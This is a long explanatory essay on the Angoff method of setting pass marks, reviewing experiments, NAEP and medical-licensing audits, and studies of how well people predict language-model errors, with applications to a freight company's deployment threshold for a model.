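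The judges had good reason to revise their estimates, because the organisers had presented the figures as real results. An expert who has guessed 60% should reconsider on learning that 80% of borderline examinees got the item right. But if the judges had known their candidates well, they should have resisted the false figures more than the true ones. When judges don't, their final ratings are only as good as the data, and the panel is not an independent check on it. This matters in practice because seeing data usually changes the result. In *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, Margolis and Clauser (2014) found that cut scores changed significantly after judges saw the data on all the medical licensing panels they studied.

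One possible remedy is to warn the judges. Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, told three panels that some of the data were wrong, without saying which. According to Peabody, they reused the items and false figures from the 2009 experiment, told the judges about that experiment, and asked them to use a figure only if they believed it. The judges relied on the data less than earlier panels had, but the accuracy of a figure still made little difference to how much they changed their estimates. The warning made them more sceptical of all the data but did not help them find the errors.

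A mistake at a medical board gave a partly different result. Peabody analysed the ratings that 46 physicians gave 120 questions online, without discussion. After each first rating, the physician saw the correct answer and the percentage of barely qualified doctors who would answer correctly, and could then revise the rating. The organisers had accidentally reversed the percentages, so 90% appeared as 10%.

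Peabody concludes that most of the physicians ignored the false figures and relied on their own sense of difficulty. The exceptions were six physicians whose final ratings correlated with the false figures at between 0.65 and 0.94. "Ignored" is a little strong for the others, because the correlation with the false figures rose by at least 0.1 for 36 of the 46 physicians, including those six. The study had no comparison group with correct data, so it is hard to say how far the ratings would have moved anyway.

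Peabody suggests that the size of the errors explains the difference from the earlier experiments. The second question these physicians saw was one that 80% of barely qualified doctors would get right, but the screen showed 20%. Anyone who noticed that might well have distrusted all the data that followed. Experts may therefore notice absurd data but miss errors of ordinary size.

The physicians' own sense of difficulty was not a good alternative. Before they saw any figures, the average physician's ratings had almost no correlation with the questions' real difficulty. Single judges normally do worse than a panel's average, but this is still a poor result for doctors rating an exam in their own profession.

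### When the judges do not know the answer

Panels often include people with different specialities, so some judges will rate questions they could not answer. In *Effect of Content Knowledge on Angoff-Style Standard Setting Judgments*, Margolis, Mee and colleagues (2016) had experts answer medical licensing questions and then estimate how minimally proficient examinees would do on them. Judges gave lower estimates for questions they had answered wrongly. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for how hard each question seemed and how strict each judge was. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) reported the same pattern in a conference version of the work, which used 45 items.

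The researchers then tested whether giving judges the correct answer would have the same effect as their already knowing it. Being given the answer did not change their estimates. This makes sense if judges partly use their own experience of a question to decide how hard it is, because a judge who reads that the answer is C does not learn how easily a competent person would have reached it.

Clauser and Hambleton (2014) examined the usual requirement that every judge rate every item and found that questions on unfamiliar content may seem artificially difficult, which could lower the passing score. Peabody's physicians also relied more on the data when they had got a question wrong, changing their ratings by an average of 6.7 points on those questions, compared with 5.5 on those they got right.

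This could lead a logistics panel to demand least on the questions where a mistake could cause a fire. Suppose three of 12 judges handle dangerous goods and the other nine work in customs or road haulage. The nine may find the questions on segregating dangerous goods hard, assume that a barely competent planner would too, and give low estimates. The organisers could partly avoid this by letting judges skip questions outside their speciality, or by having only the specialists rate the segregation questions.

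### A panel that hardly moved

In *Effect of Trainee Performance Data on Standard-Setting Judgments* (Prenner, McGaghie and colleagues, 2018), 12 physicians set a passing score for a 35-item test on telemetry, the continuous monitoring of hospital patients' heart rhythms. They rated all the items, saw how trainee doctors had done on each one, and immediately rated them again. Their average passing score rose from 86.2% to 86.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With either score, trainees had to get 31 of the 35 items right to pass.

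These judges used the Mastery Angoff method, in which they consider a trainee who is well prepared to work safely with little or no supervision, instead of a borderline candidate. Trainees who fail get more training and retake the test until they pass. The judges knew that the data came from doctors who had never had formal telemetry training.

In an ordinary Angoff study, if half of examinees miss an item, that is evidence about the borderline candidate. Here it showed only that untrained doctors did not yet know something the course would teach them. If the item was essential, the judges had no reason to expect less of a trained doctor. Several items kept ratings near 100% even though trainees had done much worse on them.

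The different question may not be the whole explanation, because the data affected ratings of individual items. Trainees had averaged 97.5% on the four items whose ratings rose most and 49.5% on the four whose ratings fell most. The rises and falls roughly cancelled out in the total. The study also used one panel at one hospital, and no comparison panel answered the ordinary Angoff question about the same items. Prenner and colleagues mention another study in which judges raised a standard substantially after learning that many trainees could meet it without training.

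Still, the Mastery Angoff question is close to asking how often a model should get each item right before a company relies on it. The study gives some reason to think a panel could answer that question consistently. It does not show that the answer would be right, since nobody checked whether doctors who got 31 items right went on to read monitors safely.

The standard was also very demanding. Of the untrained doctors who took the pilot test, 28 of 30 residents and all 14 cardiology fellows would have failed. Such a high failure rate is acceptable when people who fail can train and try again. A company that set a similar standard for a model might have to wait for a better model, or give up on one that would have been useful with some supervision.

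### Language models as the judges

People find it hard to predict how borderline candidates will perform, so software might do it equally well. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab (2026) compared ten faculty members with five language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Both groups estimated the performance of minimally competent second-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates on a 120-question exam. The models got the same training slides, correct answers and information about students' past grades as the faculty. Judges in both groups worked without discussion.

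The faculty set an average pass mark of 69.1% and the models 68.9%. After the same allowance for measurement error, 52 of the 73 students passed under either mark. The models' individual pass marks ranged from 66% to 72%, while the faculty's ranged from 59% to 81%, so a faculty panel's result depends much more on who is on it.

The models' estimates also correlated somewhat more strongly with the students' real results (0.55, against 0.44 for the faculty), but with 120 questions that difference could be chance. The comparison used the results of all 73 students, so it does not directly show how well either group predicted borderline students' results. The models' close agreement might reflect similar training data as much as accuracy, in which case they could share a bias, as human judges can.

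Kassab's experiment is about predicting how people will perform. It suggests that a language model could help set a pass mark for human planners, which a company might then apply to a language model. It provides no evidence that models or the faculty members can predict which questions a language model will get wrong.

### From human candidates to models

The judges in these experiments knew the subject, and many knew the examinees personally. They still made large errors in estimating performance on single items, and often failed to notice false data. Logistics specialists would probably do worse at predicting the answers of a barely acceptable language model, since none of them has ever supervised one. But this is an inference, because none of the experiments asked judges to predict a model's answers.

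The content-knowledge experiments give one reason to expect judges to predict a model's performance less accurately than a person's. Judges seem to use their own difficulty with a question as a guide to other people's, which is reasonable. But in Li and colleagues' comparison, the difficulty of medical questions for students matched their difficulty for models poorly, so a judge's own difficulty is a much weaker guide to a model's. The falsified-data experiments suggest another problem. Judges with no experience of models would probably rely even more on the results the organisers showed them, and would be less able to notice if those results came from an unrepresentative test or an older version of the model.

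The inference may overstate the problem. Familiarity helped the sixth-grade teachers less than one might expect, so its absence may matter less than it seems. Specialists' errors about models might also be large on individual items but mostly cancel out in the total. A company could check fairly cheaply by asking a panel to estimate a particular model's success rate on each item, running the model on every item many times, and comparing the estimates with the actual rates.

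## Audits and reviews of working panels

Researchers have also audited panels whose cut scores were used in practice. The longest dispute concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey that has tested samples of schoolchildren since 1969. NAEP set its standards with a modified Angoff procedure, although it publishes results only for groups, so no child passes or fails. Outside evaluators obtained the judges' ratings.

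### The 1992 panels

In 1990 the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, adopted three achievement levels called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Bourque (2009) writes in *A History of NAEP Achievement Levels* that US school tests of the 1970s and 1980s usually had one passing score, low enough for most students to pass. The board wanted more demanding standards.

In 1992 the testing organisation ACT ran panels for mathematics and reading in grades 4, 8 and 12. The judges rated every item once for each of three achievement levels. On a 100-item test, that makes 300 estimates per judge in each of the three rounds.

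A panel from the National Academy of Education then evaluated the results in *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (Shepard, Glaser and colleagues, 1993). The panel ran four field studies, each with more than 1,000 students, concluded that the levels were unreasonably high, and advised NAEP to drop the Angoff method. *Yet Another Report Assails NAEP Assessment Methods* (Viadero, 1993) reports that the panel compared NAEP results with teachers' ratings of students and with several other tests. In all but one comparison, more students reached the levels than NAEP had reported. The panel also found that the judges "could not maintain a consistent view" of the borderline student.

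### How much the judges disagreed

The judges' final cut scores in mathematics varied about a third to a half as much as students' scores. According to the National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017), the cut scores had standard deviations of 12.7 to 18.5 points, while students' scores had a standard deviation of about 40. Shepard told Viadero that the judges differed from each other almost as much as students did on the whole test, but the spread in these figures is smaller.

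That is still a lot of disagreement. If the standard deviation is 14 points, the middle two thirds of the judges span 28 points, roughly the gap between an average student and one at the 25th percentile. More rounds did not reliably bring the judges closer together. In reading, they were further apart after the last round than after the first for four of the nine cut scores.

The panels' averages were more stable. ACT had split each panel into two groups that followed the same procedure on different halves of the items. ACT's reported standard errors imply that the two groups' cut scores differed by about 6 points on average in mathematics and 9 in reading. The largest gap was about 18 points, for the Advanced level in grade 4 reading.

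### Different questions, different standards

NAEP converts cut scores to a common scale that accounts for item difficulty, so judges with a consistent idea of the borderline student should reach roughly the same cut score whichever items they rate. For the Basic level in grade 4 mathematics, however, the cut scores differed considerably depending on which items the judges rated.

| Items used to set the cut score | Cut score | Students at or above it |
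|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 190.8 | 80% |
| Short answer | 218.3 | 52% |
| Extended response | 266.5 | 6% |
| Easy items | 187.4 | 82% |
| Difficult items | 205.8 | 66% |

For the extended-response items, the judges picked out examples of borderline work instead of estimating probabilities, so that figure is not a fair test of the Angoff method. But they used the Angoff method for both multiple-choice and short-answer items, and the choice between those two item types moved 28% of the country's fourth-graders across the cutoff. The gap between easy and hard items suggests that judges expected too little of borderline students on easy items and too much on hard ones, as Shepard also reported in 1995.

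The inconsistency did not appear everywhere. For Proficient mathematics in grade 4, multiple-choice and short-answer items gave almost identical cut scores, 246.7 and 246.9. ACT could not explain the differences it did find, and more than 20 years later the National Academies wrote that there was still no definitive explanation. One possible explanation is that different kinds of question legitimately call for different standards.

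Shepard's panel advised the board not to report results by level until someone had explained the differences, but the board reported them anyway. It lowered the mathematics cut scores by one standard error, kept the reading cut scores unchanged, and averaged the results from the different item types.

A logistics company could easily have the same problem. If it replaced a multiple-choice exam with one in which the model drafts bookings, the same judges might set a much higher or lower standard without having changed their minds about what the work requires.

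### "Fundamentally flawed"

The 1996 science panels gave the critics more evidence. Almost no students reached Advanced in any grade, and the eighth-grade judges said they were not confident that they agreed on how students at each level perform. ACT called these judges back, and they lowered their cut scores. The board was still dissatisfied. After looking at international tests and other results, its committee recommended resetting seven of the nine science cut scores. The board then had science educators write new descriptions of the levels to fit the new scores. These described what students at those scores could do, although the levels were originally meant to define what students should be able to do.

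The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) called the whole process "fundamentally flawed". The council found the results unbelievable because so few students were rated Advanced compared with the number who did well in advanced courses. It also objected that the cut scores depended on the type and difficulty of the items, and cited research showing that judges have trouble estimating probabilities for borderline students.

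The council suggested that judges may round high probabilities up, for example from 0.95 to 1.00, which would make the Advanced cut score too high. The 1992 mathematics ratings do not fit this explanation well, since easy items gave a lower Advanced cut score than difficult ones in all three grades. But rounding could still matter for a deployment threshold. If judges rounded 0.95 up to 1.00 on each of 100 dangerous-goods items, the cut score would rise from 95 to 100, and the company would go from accepting five errors to accepting none.

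The science episode is also a warning about what can happen after the panel has finished its work. If the panel's cut score would reject every model on the market, managers will be tempted to lower it until one passes, and then describe whatever that model can do as the standard.

### The defence

The board's chairman, Mark Musick, responded to the 1993 evaluation by saying that setting standards was a matter of policy and informed judgement, not "a scientific search for 'truth'". The council accepted much of this, writing that "true" achievement levels do not exist. If they don't, critics cannot prove a cut score wrong just by showing that it is higher than another test's. The board had asked for demanding standards, so a panel that delivers them has not necessarily misjudged anything.

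Musick and other testing experts also told Viadero that the evaluators had ignored favourable data. For example, about the same share of students reached the NAEP levels on Kentucky's state tests as on NAEP.

ACT's analysis of the 1992 mathematics ratings also supports the defenders. ACT sorted 619 item ratings by level according to the judges' estimates, then checked whether students at the cut score for that level had at least a 65% chance of answering correctly. They did in 83% of cases overall, 97% for Basic and 72% for Advanced. Within each grade and level, the judges' estimates correlated with the statistical ones at between 0.78 and 0.93, much higher than for most judges in the experiments.

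The council criticised the process but admitted that "no clearly proven alternatives exist". *Research Council Pledges Help in Setting NAEP Levels* (Hoff, 1998) reports that Musick complained to the council's researchers that they had given only sketchy details of how to fix it. Ronald Hambleton and colleagues published a formal response to the council in 2000, and several measurement specialists, including Michael Kane, had already answered earlier criticisms.

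The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) partly supported both sides. Its committee found that the 1992 procedures were well documented and in line with what specialists knew at the time. Some procedures that were new then, such as giving judges written descriptions of each level, are now best practice. The committee also found that the share of students at Advanced was generally consistent with the share who did well on international tests and in advanced courses, which weakens the council's complaint that the results were unbelievable. But the committee agreed that the judges' ratings varied considerably and that the board had published results without resolving this.

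### Where the dispute stands

In 1994 Congress made the achievement levels provisional until the federal commissioner for education statistics finds them "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". They were still provisional some time after August 2023, when Davidson reviewed the evidence for the board in *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*. Davidson found support for most of the descriptions of what students at each level can do, but did not try to determine whether the cut scores are correct.

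The 2017 committee advised against setting new cut scores, largely because that would break the record of trends over time. It recommended ending the provisional status once researchers had shown that the tests, descriptions and cut scores match. The committee also credited the levels with some validity because people had used them for 25 years and were familiar with them. As the council had pointed out in the 1990s, a cut score can be useful for tracking change even if it is in the wrong place. But a company deciding whether to let a model book dangerous cargo needs the threshold to be in roughly the right place the first time.

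NAEP Validity Studies' *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards for the National Assessment* (2021) notes that even after 20 years of improvements, the board's methods still occasionally gave "unreasonable" results, as in the 2009 science assessment.

### Eighteen medical-licensing panels

NAEP is a hard case for any standard-setting method. The National Academies point out that its judges had to define achievement for students taught under many different curricula, while a licensing panel can ask what someone needs to know to practise safely. Angoff panels remain common in medicine, and *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* cites a survey showing that most UK medical schools use the method for final exams.

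The largest study of working panels in licensing is by Margolis and Clauser, who analysed 18 panels for three medical licensing exams. Seeing performance data changed the cut score significantly on every panel, and on most panels this made a nontrivial difference to the share of candidates who would fail. The judges' ratings generally moved closer together. Saunders and Linton had found the same narrowing in seven earlier cases where judges saw how many people would pass (*The Effect of Examinee Pass/Fail Information on the Level of Passing Score*, 1985).

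The cut scores did not move consistently up or down in either study. In a 2011 dissertation on the 18 panels, Margolis took this as a sign that the judges were not simply matching their ratings to the data. This is weak evidence, because the cut scores of panels that copied the data would also move in different directions, depending on whether the first ratings had been too high or too low. Judges in the falsified-data experiment also changed their ratings as readily when the figures were wrong as when they were right.

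A company's choice of data can determine which models pass. Poorly chosen data will probably still make the judges agree more, even if it makes the cut score worse.

### Consistency within a single judge

A panel's figures can also hide judges who contradict themselves. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, the study of eight judges at the University of Nottingham's medical school, measured this directly. The researchers added up each judge's ratings to get that judge's personal pass mark. They then worked out how able a student would have to be to score exactly that mark, and calculated the student's chance of answering each question correctly:

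*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the student's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question. The value *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and *c* is the chance that a very weak student guesses correctly.

The average gap of 0.14 between ratings and calculated chances therefore measures how far judges' ratings depart from their own pass marks, not whether those marks are sensible. A judge whose pass mark is 15 points too high would still have a gap of zero if every rating matched the chances of a student who scores at that mark.

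By this measure the Nottingham panel did fairly well. Its average ratings correlated with the calculated chances at 0.83 and 0.84 on the two tests, and the researchers did not consider the errors serious. But ratings for some individual questions were much less accurate. On one, two judges gave ratings of 0.80 and 0.75, while the calculated chances were 0.31 and 0.36.

The study lists these two judges' ratings for 20 questions on the first test. Both judges overrated the borderline student by more than 0.2 on the same four questions, and neither did so on any other. The sample is very small and the questions may have been faulty, but shared mistaken ideas about what students find easy would produce this pattern. Averaging the judges' ratings would not correct errors they share.

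### Agreement among judges who lack the same information

A company can use these audits to find out whether its judges agree, whether a second panel would reach a similar cut score, and how many models would pass. The National Academies quote Kane as saying that consistent results rule out one objection to a cut score, while inconsistent results "do not justify any conclusions". A company therefore has reason to check for consistency, and to worry if its panel's results are inconsistent.

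Passing the check is only weak evidence that the cut score is right, so the company also needs evidence from outside the panel. The National Research Council gives the example of military enlistment standards, which depend on how likely recruits with different scores are to complete their training. Schools have no agreed outcome of this kind, which is one reason the NAEP dispute has lasted so long. A freight company can measure outcomes by counting rejected bookings and misdeclared cargo.

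Without such evidence, agreement can be misleading. Suppose 12 logistics specialists estimate how often a barely acceptable model would correctly leave the permit number field blank when the file contains no permit number. They all say 0.95, because any planner would leave it blank. The standard deviation of their estimates is zero, even though none of them knows that models sometimes invent such numbers.

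Suppose one of the 12 judges has seen a model invent permit numbers and gives a rating of 0.50. The panel's average falls only to 0.91, and the standard deviation rises from zero to 0.13. This panel is better informed than the unanimous one, but an auditor who looked only at agreement would prefer the unanimous one. Unless the organisers ask the dissenting judge to explain the rating, the panel may treat the only informed estimate as an outlier.

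## Studies of whether people can predict a model's errors

Judges who are unfamiliar with a language model can write wrong probabilities for the test items, or they can overlook a failure mode, so that no item tests for it. Most of the relevant research bears on the first mistake, because it measures how well people predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. A few studies bear on the second by showing which errors experts overlook. Nobody appears to have measured how far either mistake moves a cut score.

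### Predicting from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, ran the survey that much of the later work builds on. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked for a revised estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

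When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually left their estimates unchanged because the questions had little to do with each other, so the researchers favoured pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates. They also trained a program on the responses to predict when people would revise. By its estimates, people revise 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, a right answer to an easy question about colour would barely affect what people expect on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would make them doubt the model.

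This reasoning is sensible for a person but can fail for a model. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but not in another that was almost identical. Respondents who saw the model's correct answers became more confident about the questions it later got wrong.

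Vafa and colleagues also compared predictions about people with predictions about models, using 585 pairs of questions on school chemistry and logic. The answers came from 15 people and several language models, and respondents did not know which were which. Respondents' confidence was a much clearer guide to the people's accuracy than to the models'. Whether they were confident that an answer would be right or that it would be wrong, they were correct more often when a person had given it.

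Because respondents could not tell the two apart, this comparison mainly shows that models' mistakes follow a different pattern from people's. It does not show how well people predict a model's mistakes when they know it is a model, as a logistics panel would.

The respondents were also members of the public, who earned $2.50 for 15 pairs of predictions about unnamed models. Freight specialists would know the subject better and have more time. The models in the study are long out of date, so its figures are weak evidence of how often current models surprise people.

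### When mistakes are costly

The survey's best-known finding is that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people choose what to use a model for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People who see the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all three kinds of question. If they give it equal numbers of each, it will get a third of them wrong, whereas the weaker model will make no mistakes if people use it only for arithmetic.

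To test this, Vafa and colleagues combined their program's estimates of people's beliefs with eight models' real answers. Write *b* for a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if *b* − α(1 − *b*) is at least zero, which means that *b* must be at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the person needs to be 50% confident, and with α = 99 they need to be 99% confident. The researchers averaged the scores over question pairs and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

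| Confidence needed | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, has the best score at 50% and 90% and the worst at 99%, though the reversal is small. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly how much people would doubt the model on those questions. That was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The score doesn't measure how many questions each model got wrong, which a company would care about.

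Suppose a strong model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and a weak one gets 500 wrong. If people accept 62% of the strong model's wrong answers and 61% of the weak one's, they accept 124 mistakes from the strong model and 305 from the weak one. The strong model scores worse on the percentage of wrong answers accepted, but it does less damage because people accept fewer of its mistakes in total.

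By these estimates, people would have been about 60% confident in the wrong answers of every model tested, which is a firmer reason for concern. A panel needs to do much better than that on items where a mistake could cause a fire.

### Human difficulty as a guide to model difficulty

People seem to judge an AI system by what its successes and failures would mean in a person. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. A failure on a task that humans find easy, or a success on one they find hard, strongly affected their view of the AI's overall performance. This distorted their beliefs and could lead to poor decisions about whether to use the AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar result by Papenmeier and colleagues,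 whose participants thought a model less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy".

This could have a perverse effect on a panel estimating how a barely acceptable model would do. Suppose the organisers show the judges a chatbot that fails to add up the weights of five pallets. If the judges conclude that such models are generally weak, they will lower their estimates on every item, which will lower the cut score and make the exam easier for models to pass. An impressive demonstration would have the opposite effect. Judges who are asked what the work requires have no such reason to change their ratings.

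People also expect an AI system that does well on one task to do well on others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants kept expecting this even after they had seen evidence against it. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but this pattern is less reliable for narrower tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied greatly between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, and concluded that users need to validate a model on each task separately. For example, a model might predict customs delays well but damage claims badly from the same shipping records.

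More recent evidence suggests that familiarity with AI has not removed the problem. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that simple tasks would take them 99 seconds on their own, and they took 93.7. With AI help, they predicted 43.3 seconds but took 86.2. The experiment measured time, not errors, but it shows the same contrast between predictions about people and predictions about AI.

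Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared several families of models and found that they do better on questions people find easy, so how hard people find a question gives some indication of whether a model will get it wrong. However, making models larger and training them further to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions that users could trust them to answer correctly. Schellaert argues in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that human supervision will not solve this, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong answers.

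A judge's sense of difficulty may therefore order items reasonably well when they range from very easy to very hard. It is less useful for finding the easy items that a model unexpectedly fails, to which judges will assign probabilities close to 1.

### Questions a model should not miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), a November 2026 benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on this kind of item. It has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four near-identical versions. Each family started from a question that people could answer without special knowledge and that a leading model would look absurd for getting wrong. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

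Each model tried each question six times. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of tries, and the weakest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 68.7%. The researchers also estimated how often a model would make no mistakes on a whole family, with four tries at each of the four versions. By that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 18.6%.

No Angoff panel has rated these questions, but human results suggest what a judge would have written. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the original question in each family without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. A judge who pictured an ordinary adult would probably write .90 or .95. A judge asked what the work requires might write .99, because any useful model should be able to count mugs. A judge asked about a barely acceptable model, but familiar only with people, would probably assume that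 the model counts as well as anyone and write at least .95.

These are the cut scores, and the number of models that would pass, if the panel gave every item the same estimate.

| Estimate for each item | Cut score out of 544, rounded up | Models that pass, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| .90 | 490 | 12 |
| .95 | 517 | 6 |
| .97 | 528 | 2 |
| .99 | 539 | 0 |

All four estimates are plausible, yet two thirds of the models pass under one and none pass under another. On easy items, a difference of a few hundredths in the estimate can decide whether a model passes. Human judges are rarely that precise. The Nottingham medical panel, for example, had an average error of 0.14 per item.

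People may also do worse on these questions than a judge would expect. Kelly and colleagues chose all 315 of their candidate questions to be easy for humans, but people got only 80.3% of them right. The 90.8% figure is for the questions left after the researchers removed any that fewer than three of the four people solved or that failed a quality check. Nearly all the wrong answers were people's own mistakes and not the result of faulty questions.

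A panel could arrive at a sensible total and still be wrong about which items a model will miss. People did worst on the candidate questions about mathematics and following rules (76%) and best on those about pictures (84%), whereas the models did best on mathematics and rules (98%) and worst on pictures (83%). The people and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better.

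Reading text in images and counting objects were among the easiest kinds of question for people and among the hardest for models. This could matter in freight. A judge would probably give a high estimate for copying a container number from a photograph and a lower one for working out a delivery order from a list of constraints, but a model may be more likely to get the delivery order right.

Some failures would be almost impossible to foresee. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models answered that version correctly on 30 of 108 tries (28%), compared with 313 of 324 tries (97%) on the other three versions combined. The researchers had checked that all four versions followed the same logic, so a judge would have estimated roughly the same success rate for each, perhaps .95.

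These results exaggerate the problem for ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their test models had failed. Selecting questions that seem easy for people but that models fail could by itself weaken or reverse the link between human and model difficulty, so the correlation of −0.64 is not an estimate for a logistics exam. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers wrote the questions, so the failures are not limited to the models used for selection.

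### Experts whose ratings matched the models' results

The best evidence that professionals can tell which tasks a model will get right comes from *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 models and a group of human experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The experts, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in or near their own specialities and rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

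The experts were right about 20% of the time and the models between 14% and 26%. The experts' accuracy rose with how feasible they rated a task, from about 5% on the tasks they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were also more accurate on tasks that the experts had rated more feasible or less difficult, but the models' own ratings had no consistent relationship with their accuracy.

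This suggests that experts' sense of difficulty has some use in predicting models' errors. The experts rated the tasks without being asked about models, much as an Angoff judge considers an item while knowing little about the examinee.

This may be compatible with *Humanity's First Exam* if judges are good at recognising tasks that give too little information but bad at recognising tasks that a model will misread. Some experimental results depend on facts that nobody has yet, rather than following from established principles, and are hard for people and models alike. Similarly, a booking with no cargo weight in the file is hard for any examinee. The mug question, however, contains everything needed to answer it, and the model misreads the picture. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

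The experts' ratings also provide only a ranking. An Angoff judge has to estimate how often the model will succeed, such as 70% or 95% of the time, and Sehwag and colleagues did not ask the experts for such estimates.

### Forecasting test scores

Nobody appears to have published a study in which trained professionals predicted which questions a model would get wrong. The closest is a pilot in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025). It asked seven doctoral students in machine learning and language processing to read descriptions of tests and predict the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4o on each test.

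The students' 140 predictions were off by an average of 19.6 percentage points. Although they research language models, they did only slightly better than if they had guessed the average score every time, which would have given an average error of 21.7 points. The sample was small, and an Angoff panel would have more information because it would see the questions, while the students saw only descriptions. Still, the result suggests that adding an AI specialist to a logistics panel might help less than one would hope.

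In the main experiment, the forecasters were language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by an average of 14.8 points on 1,523 results from 2025, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average every time. The second method had an advantage because it used the real average of all the results, which no forecaster would know in advance. GPT-5 was more useful for predicting which of two similar tests would be harder than for predicting the score.

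Park and colleagues then went through the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy and classified what had gone wrong.

| Forecaster's mistake | Share of the 100 largest errors |
|---|---|
| Staying too close to the score from random guessing | 34% |
| Underestimating how errors build up over several steps | 32% |
| Assuming that general ability carries over to the task | 22% |
| Other | 12% |

Human judges could easily make the same mistakes. The usual advice to rate a four-option item at 25% or more might encourage them to start from chance. The second mistake is probably more serious for a company that tests whole bookings. If a booking takes six steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole booking right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A judge who rates the whole booking at 95% because every step looks easy overestimates the model's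 success rate by about 21 percentage points.

The organisers also can't rely on the model's own estimate of how well it will do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to predict their own success on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they could not. A model's estimates might help judges sort the items by difficulty, but the judges would need to correct for its overconfidence.

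### Errors that experts overlook

Predicting whether a model will get a test item right does not reveal kinds of error that no item covers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied what scientists notice when they test a question-answering system on their own papers. Three scientists first helped compile a list of 20 kinds of error from 68 questions and answers. Ten others then tested the system on papers they had written.

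The ten scientists easily spotted answers that were wrong or incomplete. The list appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly faulty citations and subtle fabrications. The study was small and qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how much difference the list made.

The scientists' knowledge still helped. One answer described how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it. The model's developer noted only that the answer lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it also confused the order of the tests. A panel of AI developers would presumably miss many such errors in freight work.

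But these scientists were as well placed as anyone to judge the answers, which they had in front of them. An Angoff judge has a harder task because they must predict the error before seeing any answer. If a scientist can overlook a bad citation in an answer about their own paper, a freight specialist might well not think to test whether a model invents permit numbers.

Models can also fail by not finishing a task. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models three times each on a task in automating medical assessment. Several made no mistakes in the runs they finished but failed to finish at least one. These failures mattered more than differences in accuracy in deciding which models were usable. A judge who considers items one at a time thinks about whether the model will answer correctly and has no obvious reason to consider whether it will fail to answer.

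Other failures appear only when exam questions depart from the usual cases. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or had accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after researchers had changed the key condition. In freight, a comparable question might involve a carrier that refuses a cargo the general rules allow. An exam that covers only the general rules would not test whether the model accounts for such exceptions.

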